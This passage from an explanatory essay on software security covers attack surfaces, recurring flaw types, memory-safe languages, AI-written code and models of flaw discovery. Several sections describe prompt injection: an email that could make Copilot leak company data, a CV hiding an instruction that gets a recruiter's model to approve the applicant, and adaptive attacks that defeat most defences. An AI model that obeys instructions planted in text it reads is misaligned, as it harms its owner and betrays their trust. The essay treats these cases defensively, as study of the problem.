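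Old features stay because somebody still depends on them. Telnet, which dates from 1969, lets people log in to a distant computer but sends their passwords without encryption. Safer replacements have existed since the 1990s, but factories and telephone companies own equipment that supports nothing else, and other owners don't know that Telnet is switched on. In January 2026 the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed machines, was tracking nearly 800,000 addresses that appeared to run Telnet. That month, a flaw dating from 2015 was revealed in one widely distributed Telnet server that let outsiders log in as root without a password.

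### Borrowed code

Programmers rarely write a whole application themselves. They use libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines, and those libraries use other libraries, so few owners could name most of the components in their applications. Black Duck, a company that audits software, reported in 2025 that 97 per cent of the commercial codebases it had examined contained open-source code, with an average of 911 open-source components per application.

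The Log4Shell vulnerability came from a feature of Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep a log of events, such as failed logins. Its volunteer developers added the feature in 2013, at a user's request, to let Log4j fetch information from other computers when it processed a certain kind of expression. They did not stop the feature from acting on text from outsiders. In December 2021 it became public that anyone who could get such an expression into a log could make the server load and run a program of their choice. Getting one into a log was often easy, because servers log many things that strangers send them, including user names and search terms.

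Many owners did not know whether they had Log4j. A Google team found that more than 80 per cent of the affected packages in the main public collection of Java packages used Log4j only through another package. If a routine receives a user name and passes it to Log4j, Log4j becomes part of the attack surface too. Manadhata and colleagues call code reached this way an indirect entry point. They had no tool that could find indirect entry points automatically, so their totals for the file servers are underestimates.

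Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately put a hidden backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that one unpaid developer had maintained for years. Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and released two versions containing the backdoor in early 2024. The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ, but some versions of Linux included a modified copy of OpenSSH that notified another part of the system when it started. The library that sent this notification also loaded XZ's library, so XZ's code ran inside the program that checks logins. Anyone with a particular secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

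Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the trap door in March 2024 because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and few working servers had it. An administrator who had read all of OpenSSH's source code would have found nothing wrong. Part of the attack was hidden in files that looked like test data, and a step needed to activate it appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public source code. As with Thompson's compiler, the source people were likely to inspect did not show what the finished program would do.

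An accurate list of components would have helped with Log4Shell, because owners could have checked whether they needed the patch. It would have helped much less with XZ before Freund's discovery, because it would have shown only the latest version of a trusted compression tool.

### More devices and more connections

Routers, cars, medical devices, refrigerators and some light bulbs now contain general-purpose computers. An attacker may want to control such a device for its own sake or, as *Security at Different Layers of Abstractions* (Payne, 2016) notes, to use it as a stepping stone to something else. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that the number of connected devices, not counting computers and phones, would grow by 14 per cent in 2025, to 21.1 billion.

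The number of connections can grow much faster than the number of machines. If each of n machines can reach all the others, each belongs to n − 1 pairs. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten machines make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in machines produces more than eleven thousand times as many pairs.

Most of the opportunities these pairs create will be useless to an attacker. But an attacker who takes over one of the thousand machines can try the other 999 directly, and needs only one of them to have a suitable flaw. The owner therefore has to worry about even a minor device, such as a light bulb, because it can reach important ones, such as the payroll server.

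The formula gives the worst case, which the owner can often avoid. If each of the thousand machines can communicate only with one central server, there are 1,000 pairs. If the owner splits the machines into ten groups of a hundred with no links between groups, there are 49,500 pairs, about a tenth of the original number. The machines still have the same flaws, but an attacker can reach fewer of them.

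### Remote administration and security products

Administrators have to configure all these machines, and walking to each one takes time, so manufacturers provide a page or program for doing it remotely. This puts some of the machine's most powerful routines on a network, behind a login check. On the scale used for the file servers, a routine that runs as root and only root can reach has a weight of 1. If a flaw lets strangers skip the login check, the weight rises to 5.

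Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days that attackers exploited in edge devices in 2025. Edge devices are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. The researchers think the true figure is higher, because most of these devices cannot run monitoring software that would detect an attack. They also found that flaws in login and permission checks were common, which they took as a sign that edge devices have trouble protecting their own administrative pages.

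Many of these devices are security products. A firewall inspects traffic and blocks whatever its owner has not allowed, so it has to accept data from strangers, and it often has wide access to the network behind it. Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, of which 21 (about 23 per cent) were in security and networking products. That group includes ordinary networking equipment, so the share for firewalls and other security products alone is probably lower. Just over half of the zero-days that Google could attribute to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. Many of the flaws were basic ones, such as failing to check input.

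These figures count only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, and they leave out the attacks that firewalls blocked, so they don't show that firewalls do more harm than good. A firewall in front of a thousand machines may hide thousands of entry points and add a few of its own. But those few can be very useful to an attacker, like the single entry point with a weight of 999, so a firewall's owner still has to patch it promptly and keep its administrative page off the internet.

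### AI tools with access to accounts

An AI assistant that can read someone's email and files takes in text from strangers while holding many of its owner's privileges. An ordinary mail program also displays messages from strangers, but it doesn't follow instructions written in them. An assistant might follow them because it can mistake text in a message for instructions from its owner, a problem known as prompt injection. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could have emailed an employee and extracted company data that the assistant had access to, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

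Assistants also connect accounts that used to be separate. An assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar, a file store and a bank account connects six pairs of accounts, by the same formula as for machines. A stranger's calendar invitation could now affect a bank payment, although neither the calendar company nor the bank has changed anything. The owner can limit this by giving the assistant fewer accounts or by requiring approval for each payment, but then the assistant saves less work.

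### Surfaces that shrank

Developers have shrunk the attack surfaces of particular products, but the common industry claim that attack surfaces only ever grow is probably true of the world's computers as a whole.

Microsoft did so with Windows in the early 2000s. Howard and colleagues found that Windows Server 2003 had a much smaller attack surface than earlier versions when installed with its default settings. One reason was that Windows 2000 came with a web server switched on, while in the 2003 version the owner had to enable it. Enabling it increased the surface only slightly, whereas enabling the web server on the older Windows NT 4.0 had increased it dramatically. So how much a feature adds to the attack surface depends partly on how its designers built it. In 2004 Microsoft also turned on the firewall by default in Windows XP. The year before, the Blaster worm had spread through a Windows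 service that most home users had never knowingly used, and a firewall that refused incoming connections would have blocked it. However, the firewall also stopped some games, file-sharing programs and remote administration tools from working until users made exceptions for them.

Apple designed the iPhone to run only apps it had approved and to keep each app away from the others' data. In *Security*, a conference talk, Cheswick (2013) called iPhones and iPads his best bet for the most secure devices of the day, though he still found them "scary". He showed a list of black-market prices from 2012 on which an exploit for Apple's phone software cost $100,000 to $250,000, while one for Adobe Reader cost $5,000 to $30,000. Prices depend on demand as well as difficulty, so they are only rough evidence of how secure the software was. In return for this protection, users gave up some control over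 their phones, since Apple could refuse an app for commercial reasons as well as for security. Apple's optional Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for people at unusual risk, also blocks most message attachments and disables some web features, which makes some sites slow or unusable.

Sometimes developers remove a feature altogether. Flash, a browser add-on for animations and games, had a long history of security flaws. Adobe ended support for it at the end of 2020, and the main browsers dropped it. Thousands of games and school lessons stopped working, although volunteers have since got many of them working again with other software.

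Browser makers have also hardened their browsers considerably, and this seems to have helped. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the exploited zero-days in Google's count for 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the hardening works, but add that attackers have become better at hiding. Attackers have also shifted some of their effort to operating systems, which made up 44 per cent of the 2025 total, up from 33 per cent in 2023.

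How much an owner could remove depends on what people are willing to do without. Cheswick counted 44 programs on one Unix machine that run with root's privileges even when an ordinary user starts them. Other Unix systems he listed had between 26 and 242. He cut the list of 44 to 18, and then to 5 by arguing that most of the remaining programs did not need such privileges. The programs he cut included tools for connecting through a telephone modem and for logging in to other machines, which some people would have missed. He thought a computer that no click or command could corrupt would suit most office workers and most students, except those who play games.

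## Why the same mistakes return on new platforms

The Morris worm was a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988. By the usual estimate, it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then connected, and many of them slowed to a halt because the worm kept reinfecting them. It broke into some machines by sending finger, a program that reported who was using a machine, a line of text that was too long for it to handle. It also sent a mail program commands in place of the recipient's address, using a debugging feature that many suppliers had left switched on. And it guessed passwords, which on some accounts were the same as the user's name.

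The worm relied on memory errors, a program treating data as instructions, and weak credentials. Programmers and manufacturers have since repeated all three mistakes on new kinds of computers, including phones, home cameras and the servers that AI assistants use.

### Memory errors

The finger program had the same flaw as the greeting program. It set aside 512 bytes for a line of text, and the worm sent 536. In July 2001 the Code Red worm used an overflow in Microsoft's web server to infect about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

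The same problem later appeared on phones. In 2021 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found an iPhone exploit that arrived in a message and needed no tap from the owner. The flaw was in a decoder that Apple had taken from an open-source PDF reader to handle an old image format. The decoder miscalculated how much memory an image needed and wrote past the end of the space it had set aside. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, found that the attackers had combined more than 70,000 of the decoder's drawing operations into a small working computer. This was an unusually literal example of what Dullien describes as a weird machine.

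Google's November 2026 Android update fixed an overflow in the code that makes preview images for photos and videos. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to run code on a phone without the owner clicking anything, although Google had not confirmed any attacks. About 44 per cent of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix. Browsers have memory errors too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a 2025 flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages, in its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* of flaws that attackers have used. The flaw allowed V8 to read and write memory outside the proper bounds.

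Programmers wrote nearly all of this software in C or C++. These languages let a program use any address it can calculate, without checking that the memory there belongs to the object the programmer intended. The overflow is one result. Another is the "use after free" error, in which a program gives back a piece of memory but keeps using it, even though the memory may now hold something an attacker put there.

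Such errors are now harder to exploit. In 1988 the worm could put its own instructions into finger's memory and have the processor run them. Modern processors can block code from running in memory marked as data, and operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker often has to combine several flaws. Even so, Google's *Memory safety*, a guide for Android developers, describes memory errors as the "overwhelming majority" of the exploited zero-days that Project Zero tracks.

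### Data treated as instructions

From the 1950s, AT&T's long-distance telephone exchanges controlled calls by sending tones down the same lines that carried callers' voices. One tone meant a line was free. AT&T's engineers had published the frequencies in the company's technical journal. Callers who reproduced the tones, by whistling or with an electronic device called a blue box, could take over a line and make calls without paying. In 1976 the company began moving the control signals to separate channels that callers could not reach, which eventually solved the problem.

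By then most programs took both commands and data as text, so the same confusion was possible in them. SQL is the language that programs use to send commands to most databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by inserting the name a visitor types into an SQL command, between single quotation marks. If a Mr O'Brien types his name, the apostrophe closes the quotation after the O, and he gets an error message because the database tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command. But a visitor who carefully chooses the text after the apostrophe can make the database reveal or delete everything the shop has stored. A hacker who called himself rain.forest.puppy described this attack, now called SQL injection, in the magazine *Phrack* in December 1998.

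Cross-site scripting does the same thing to web pages. A site displays one visitor's comment to others, and if the comment contains a program, their browsers run it as though it came from the site. In October 2005 Samy Kamkar put such a program on his MySpace profile. It made anyone who viewed the profile add him as a friend, and it copied itself to the viewer's own profile. Within a day he had more than a million friend requests.

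Programmers can prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and the database parses the command before filling the gap. It then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, including any apostrophes. The programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type, because no text in the gap can change the command. Web templates that convert special symbols into harmless text by default provide a similar defence.

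### Whether prompt injection has a comparable fix

Prompt injection, named in September 2022, looks like the same mistake again. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does. David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading, because developers who accept it will expect a similar fix.

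A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can tell it which is which. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which includes both the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to the recruiter, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but none guarantees that the model will ignore an instruction in the CV. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

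There is no known equivalent of the parameterised query for a model that reads untrusted text, and David C thinks there may never be one. The NCSC has become more pessimistic about the problem. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the centre had said only that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

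Developers can limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. David C passes on a simple rule that while a model is processing text from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, a model that sees only the owner's request writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which cannot use tools, reads the emails or web pages. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the owner's rules.

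This restores some of the separation between commands and data. A hostile email can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply false information to an existing step, much as the hijacked camera could send false positions to the helicopter. The method also works badly when the owner wants the assistant to act on what a message says. A program never needs to treat a customer's name as a command, but an owner may reasonably tell an assistant to "deal with whatever my accountant asks for".

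### Missing and default credentials

In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, who later co-invented Ethernet, warned users of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, that many sites had easily guessed passwords. He reported that intruders had already crashed some of the computers and that high-school students were among those getting in. In the 1980s intruders were entering research and military machines through accounts that still had the manufacturer's password.

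The Mirai botnet of 2016 did this on a much larger scale. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under one person's control. Mirai searched the internet for devices that accepted Telnet logins and tried about 60 pairs of factory user names and passwords. These logins gave it control of about 600,000 devices at its peak, including home routers, cameras and video recorders. On 21 October 2016, Mirai devices overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

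Many AI tool servers have had an even simpler form of the problem, with no password at all. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for AI assistants to use outside tools such as databases and mailboxes. Its first version did not specify how a server should check who was connecting, but the March 2025 version added rules for this. That July the security company Knostic found 1,862 of these servers on the open internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and every one gave a list of its tools to anyone who asked. The researchers didn't try to use the tools, so it isn't clear how many servers would have let them.

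These products all worked before anyone had chosen a secret, so people could skip choosing one. An Arpanet user could pick a better password, but owners of some of the cameras Mirai infected could not change theirs, because the maker had built it into the software. Someone who writes a tool server for a single laptop may reasonably leave out the login. The mistake comes later, when someone else puts the same server on the internet.

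### Where the mistakes stand now

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities, called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It ranks the worst 25 each year, and the latest ranking dates from December 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the ranking uses 39,080 vulnerabilities that became public between June 2024 and June 2025. If *n* is the number of vulnerabilities that a kind of mistake caused and *s* is their average severity on a standard scale, then

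score = 100 × (n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min) × (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min)

where the minimums and maximums are the lowest and highest values in the data. Each fraction runs from 0 to 1, so a mistake needs to be both common and severe to score highly.

The Japanese news site @IT (2026) printed the scores. Cross-site scripting came first with 60.38. It is almost certainly the most common mistake in the data, which would make its frequency fraction 1 and its severity fraction about 0.6. SQL injection came second with 28.72. It tends to be more severe than cross-site scripting, so it must be less than half as common. According to *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021), an analysis of the formula, frequency affects the ranking far more than severity does.

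MITRE also applied the formula to 182 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and the ranking changed considerably. The table combines MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) with its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* and *On the Cusp* list, which covers places 26 to 40.

| Mistake | Rank among all published flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | Exploited flaws |
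|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Outside the top 10 | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Use after free | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Missing login check on a critical function | 21 | 4 | 11 |
| Password built into the software | 35 | Outside the top 10 | 2 |

David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites. It can still rank second on MITRE's list because MITRE counts flaws in products, and a flaw in a little-used web application counts as much as one in an application that runs on a million sites. Parameterised queries may have protected most large sites while small projects go on making the mistake. Only four of the exploited flaws were SQL injections, which fits this explanation, although attackers may also have exploited others that nobody noticed.

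Out-of-bounds writes fell from second place to fifth, but this doesn't show that programmers made fewer of them. For the first time, MITRE used the detailed categories that people had assigned to each flaw, so heap overflows, a kind of out-of-bounds write, were ranked separately, at number 16. Scores in the same family can be roughly added, since each is close to a count multiplied by an average. Adding the heap overflows' score of 5.21 to the out-of-bounds writes' 12.68 gives about 17.9, enough for third place.

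Prompt injection isn't in the top 40. One likely reason is that many AI systems are online services, whose operators can fix a flaw without publishing a record of it.

CISA reviewed the same pattern in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5 per cent of the flaws in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Lagonsin's *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (2026) gives the same percentage for types that MITRE called "unforgivable" almost two decades ago, so it is unclear exactly what the figure measures. On either reading, attackers are exploiting many mistakes that programmers have understood for years.

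### Inheritance, inexperience and incentives

The same mistakes return partly because new platforms contain old software. Android runs on Linux, a kernel that dates from 1991 and is written mostly in C. Veracode (2026), a company that tests software for flaws, found that third-party code accounted for 66 per cent of the most dangerous and long-lived vulnerabilities in the applications it examined. Inherited code explains memory errors well but default passwords less well, since a manufacturer can change the password on a new camera without touching that code.

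Another explanation is inexperience, which probably accounts for some of the early mistakes on each platform. New platforms attract developers who don't know what went wrong on the previous ones. A company that has made cameras for decades, for example, may have no experience with internet logins. But programmers knew about out-of-bounds errors and how to prevent them long before 1988. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Tony Hoare recalled offering customers in the 1960s a way to switch off his compiler's checks for these errors, which they unanimously refused. The designers of Multics also avoided most overflows by choosing PL/I. And some of the organisations still making these mistakes, such as browser makers and firewall companies, employ many security experts.

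In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined the economic incentives behind insecurity. The first product to win a large following tends to keep it, because other companies write software for it and customers find it expensive to switch. A company in such a market therefore does better by releasing its product early and fixing it later. Strict security checks would also make the product harder to write software for, just when the company most needs other developers. Buyers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they won't pay extra for security, and the seller has little reason to provide it.

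The harm from a flaw also often falls on someone else. A camera infected by Mirai usually kept working, so its owner had little reason to complain to the maker, and the people who could not reach Twitter had never bought the camera. Ross Anderson gave an older example from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the customer usually had to prove the bank wrong. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

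We could tell these explanations apart by finding cases where one cause changed and the others stayed the same. If inherited languages cause the mistakes, a company that changes its language but keeps its programmers and its market should stop making them. If inexperience causes them, trained programmers should make far fewer than untrained ones working to the same deadlines. If incentives cause them, a change in the law should be enough to prevent them, without any new technology. The cash machines are some evidence for this last prediction. Britain has banned the sale of consumer devices with universal default passwords since April 2024, so researchers could compare devices sold there with similar ones sold in countries without such a law.

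CISA's review attributes the persistence of these flaws to the culture of software companies rather than to technical difficulty. That seems right for default passwords, which a maker can avoid by printing a different password on each box. It is less convincing for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to eliminate. Memory errors can be remedied by rewriting a program in a memory-safe language, but this may take years if the program is large.

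### What happened when Android changed its new code

Android's recent history is close to an experiment on the effect of programming language. Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. A memory-safe language guarantees that a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to use. Java, for example, checks every access to a list while the program runs. Rust makes similar checks, and its compiler also tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after it has been freed.

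Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

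This worked even though millions of lines of C and C++ remained, because most memory errors are in recent code. As code ages, people find and fix its errors, and Google describes the number left as falling exponentially.

Suppose programmers write code containing 100 new memory errors every year, and people find and fix half of the remaining errors every two years. The total settles at about 341. If the programmers then write all new code in a memory-safe language, 171 errors remain after two years, 85 after four and 43 after six, without anyone rewriting old code. Suppose they instead rewrite all code that is at least six years old in the safe language, but keep writing new code in the unsafe one. The old code might be most of the system, but rewriting it removes only 43 of the 341 errors, and the programmers add another 100 the next year.

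Android's figures fit this pattern. The count fell from 223 to 50 in five years, halving about every 2.3 years. Google's programmers also kept writing C++ during that time, and net additions of Rust to Google's own Android code only slightly overtook those of C++ in 2025.

Vander Stoep estimated that Android's Rust code had 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, against about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single error in about 5 million lines, which the team caught before release, and people have had much longer to find errors in the C and C++. Still, five more undetected errors would raise the Rust figure only to 1.2, more than 800 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Many of the same developers write both kinds of code, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Google also improved other defences over the same years, and these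 may account for some of the fall in Android's total memory vulnerabilities.

The one near miss was an overflow in an image decoder, in a block of Rust code marked "unsafe". In these blocks, programmers can do things the compiler cannot check, such as communicating with hardware. They contain about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code. Another defence, which surrounds some pieces of memory with areas the program cannot access, would have turned the overflow into a crash.

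The half-life is also only an average, and some errors survive for many years. The overflow that Google fixed in November 2026 was in a file with a 2017 copyright notice, although nobody has established when the error appeared.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent the other two mistakes. A Rust program can paste a visitor's name into an SQL command or accept a default password as easily as a C program can. Log4j, the source of the Log4Shell vulnerability, is written in Java, which is memory-safe. If Google's percentages and counts cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities that weren't memory errors in 2019 and perhaps 150 in 2024. Some of the increase may come from people looking harder, but these figures give no sign that the other flaws fell along with the memory errors.

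Android's experience suggests that the language largely determines how many memory errors programmers make. It doesn't explain why other companies keep using unsafe languages, and Ross Anderson's argument still applies there. Google controls Android, has to deal with its flaws for years and could afford to train its developers. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review, and that the team withdrew medium and large ones about a quarter as often. If other companies get similar results, the safer language may spread even where nobody pays for security.

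### Whether AI-written code repeats them

Language models learn to program largely from code that people have written, so we might expect them to learn people's mistakes too. Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested this in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They gave GitHub Copilot, one of the first AI coding assistants, 89 tasks that could easily lead to well-known mistakes, many of them from the CWE Top 25. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable.

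Veracode ran a larger test in 2025, with 80 tasks and more than 100 models, and found a security flaw in 45 per cent of the solutions. The models avoided SQL injection about 80 per cent of the time, but prevented cross-site scripting in only 14 per cent of the relevant tasks. One possible reason is that a parameterised query is a standard pattern a model can copy, while preventing cross-site scripting often requires knowing which data came from an untrusted source. Newer models were better at writing working code, but their code was not noticeably more secure. Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws, so it has an interest in the result.

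AI agents that work on whole projects have also done poorly. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 per cent of them, but only 10.5 per cent of its solutions were both working and secure. The result is less bad than it sounds, because the study used only tasks on which human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability.

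Few of these tests include a fair comparison with people. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2022) does include one, in which 58 students wrote a program in C, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant introduced serious security flaws at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than the others. All four studies also used models that are now outdated, so their percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

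AI tools also let people publish software without knowing how to program. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival company Replit, examined 1,645 web applications built with Lovable, a service that creates applications from written descriptions. In 170 of them, outsiders could read data that should have been private. When a model writes Rust, the compiler rejects most memory errors, as it does for human programmers, but no compiler can detect that an application is missing a password check it needs.

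## Whether flaws can be found and fixed faster than they are made

AI systems that write software can also search it for flaws, and in 2026 they became very good at this. Whether software becomes safer depends on whether programmers find and remove flaws faster than they add them.

### A model of the stock

Suppose programmers add *a* flaws to a program each year and remove each existing flaw with probability *r*. A program that starts the year with S flaws will, on average, end it with

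S − rS + a

The number of flaws, S, stops changing when the flaws removed each year, rS, equal the flaws added, a, so it settles at a/r. With 100 new flaws a year, it settles at 1,000 if r is 0.1, and at 100 if r is 1, which means no flaw survives a full year. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows a or r for any large program. The Android example, in which 100 new errors a year led to a total of 341, used the same model with r at about 0.29.

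The average flaw survives for 1/r years, so the stock also equals the yearly arrivals multiplied by the average lifetime. This second formula is useful because researchers can sometimes measure lifetimes.

The next table shows what happens to the program with 1,000 flaws if r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there.

| Year | Flaws at start | Removed | Added | Flaws at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
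| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 300 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| 5 | 250 | 125 | 100 | 225 |
| Eventually | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Before the change, programmers removed 100 flaws a year. They remove 500 in the first year after it, but eventually return to 100 a year, although the program then has only a fifth as many flaws as before. So the number of fixes is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. Fixes could jump because searching has improved, or because programmers have become more careless and there are more flaws to find. If only searching has improved, the number of fixes should later fall even though people are searching as hard as ever.

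Real flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose 90 of the 100 new flaws each year are easy to find, with r at 0.5, and 10 are hard, with r at 0.02. The easy ones settle at 180 and the hard ones at 500, so a tenth of the new flaws make up almost three-quarters of the stock. A search method that made the hard ones as easy to find as the rest would cut their number from 500 to 20.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

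Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws in a program, another finds 40, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 50, or a fifth. If its 40 are also a fifth of all the flaws, the program has 200. The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 120 remain.

This assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the flaws the first team found than any others. The assumption fails if the teams search in similar ways. The program might have 1,000 flaws, but if both teams use a tool that can detect only 200 of them, they could easily end up with the same two lists, estimate the total at 200 and miss the other 800. Teams that divide the program between them find few flaws in common, so they estimate too many.

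Two runs of the same AI model probably search for flaws in similar ways, and two models that learned from much the same code may do so too. If they keep finding the same flaws, this may only show that they also miss the same ones.

### Whether searching used up the flaws before AI

Twenty years ago it wasn't clear that finding flaws made software safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla examined the US government's vulnerability records for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. A released version of a program changes only through patches, so if fewer flaws were left to find, people should have found fewer each quarter. He found no clear decline in any of the four. He then grouped 1,391 flaws from many programs by the year they entered the software. Among those from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 flaws were found at a clearly declining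 rate.

Rescorla estimated that flaws had a half-life of around three years, even without correcting for biases that made them seem to run out faster than they did. (He gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, and his fitted curve works out at 2.8.) In 2004, a blogger on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker took his results to mean that the supply of security flaws was "practically inexhaustible". The blogger's rule of thumb was one serious security flaw per 3,000 lines of released code, or about 10,000 in a program of 30 million lines.

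Rescorla also questioned whether researchers should report the flaws they find. Let C_pub be the damage attackers do after a flaw becomes public, and C_priv the damage they do while only they know about it. A researcher who reports a flaw causes C_pub, because many owners are slow to install the patch. A researcher who keeps quiet causes no damage unless an attacker finds the same flaw, with probability p, and then the damage is C_priv + C_pub. Reporting is therefore better only if

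p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the two kinds of damage are equal, p has to be more than one half. Rescorla thought that p was small, because two people are unlikely to find the same flaw in a program that has a nearly endless supply of them. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and to recovering from attacks.

He acknowledged that his records often listed only the recent versions that a flaw affected, which made them a poor guide to when it first appeared. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided this problem by going through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They dated 140 flaws reported in the seven and a half years from May 1998. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period, and 61 per cent of the code in the last version they studied had not changed since then.

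Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, so in this case the number left to find did seem to be shrinking. The decline was slow, as the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. A statistical model that fitted the data estimated that 67.6 per cent had been found, which would leave about 40. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted faster depletion, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the slower result.

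Neither study could measure how hard people were searching for flaws. The number of flaws reported can fall because people lose interest in an old program, or hold steady because more people are searching even as fewer flaws remain.

### How long secret flaws survive

Attackers' own collections include flaws that public reports miss. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon, 2017), a study by the research institute RAND, examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that belonged to a private group working for a government. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

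If every flaw lasted 6.9 years and 100 new ones appeared each year, the stock would level off at 690. The real lifetimes would be longer, because RAND counted only from when the group found each flaw. But the group probably kept flaws that it expected to last, and Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections. The head of a company that sells exploits told Motherboard that the average in his experience was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

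The Intercept (2017) reported that RAND found no tendency for people to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Rescorla had found none either. In his data, severe flaws ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

RAND's figures also give an estimate of Rescorla's p. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws the group was keeping secret, and over the whole 14 years they found and published 40 per cent. In *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Bruce Schneier reported a higher estimate from a study he co-wrote, which found that at least two people independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. That study included Chrome and Android, which many people search for flaws, while RAND's group was keeping flaws it hoped nobody else would find. All these figures come from human searchers using the tools of the time.

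### What Mythos Preview found in old code

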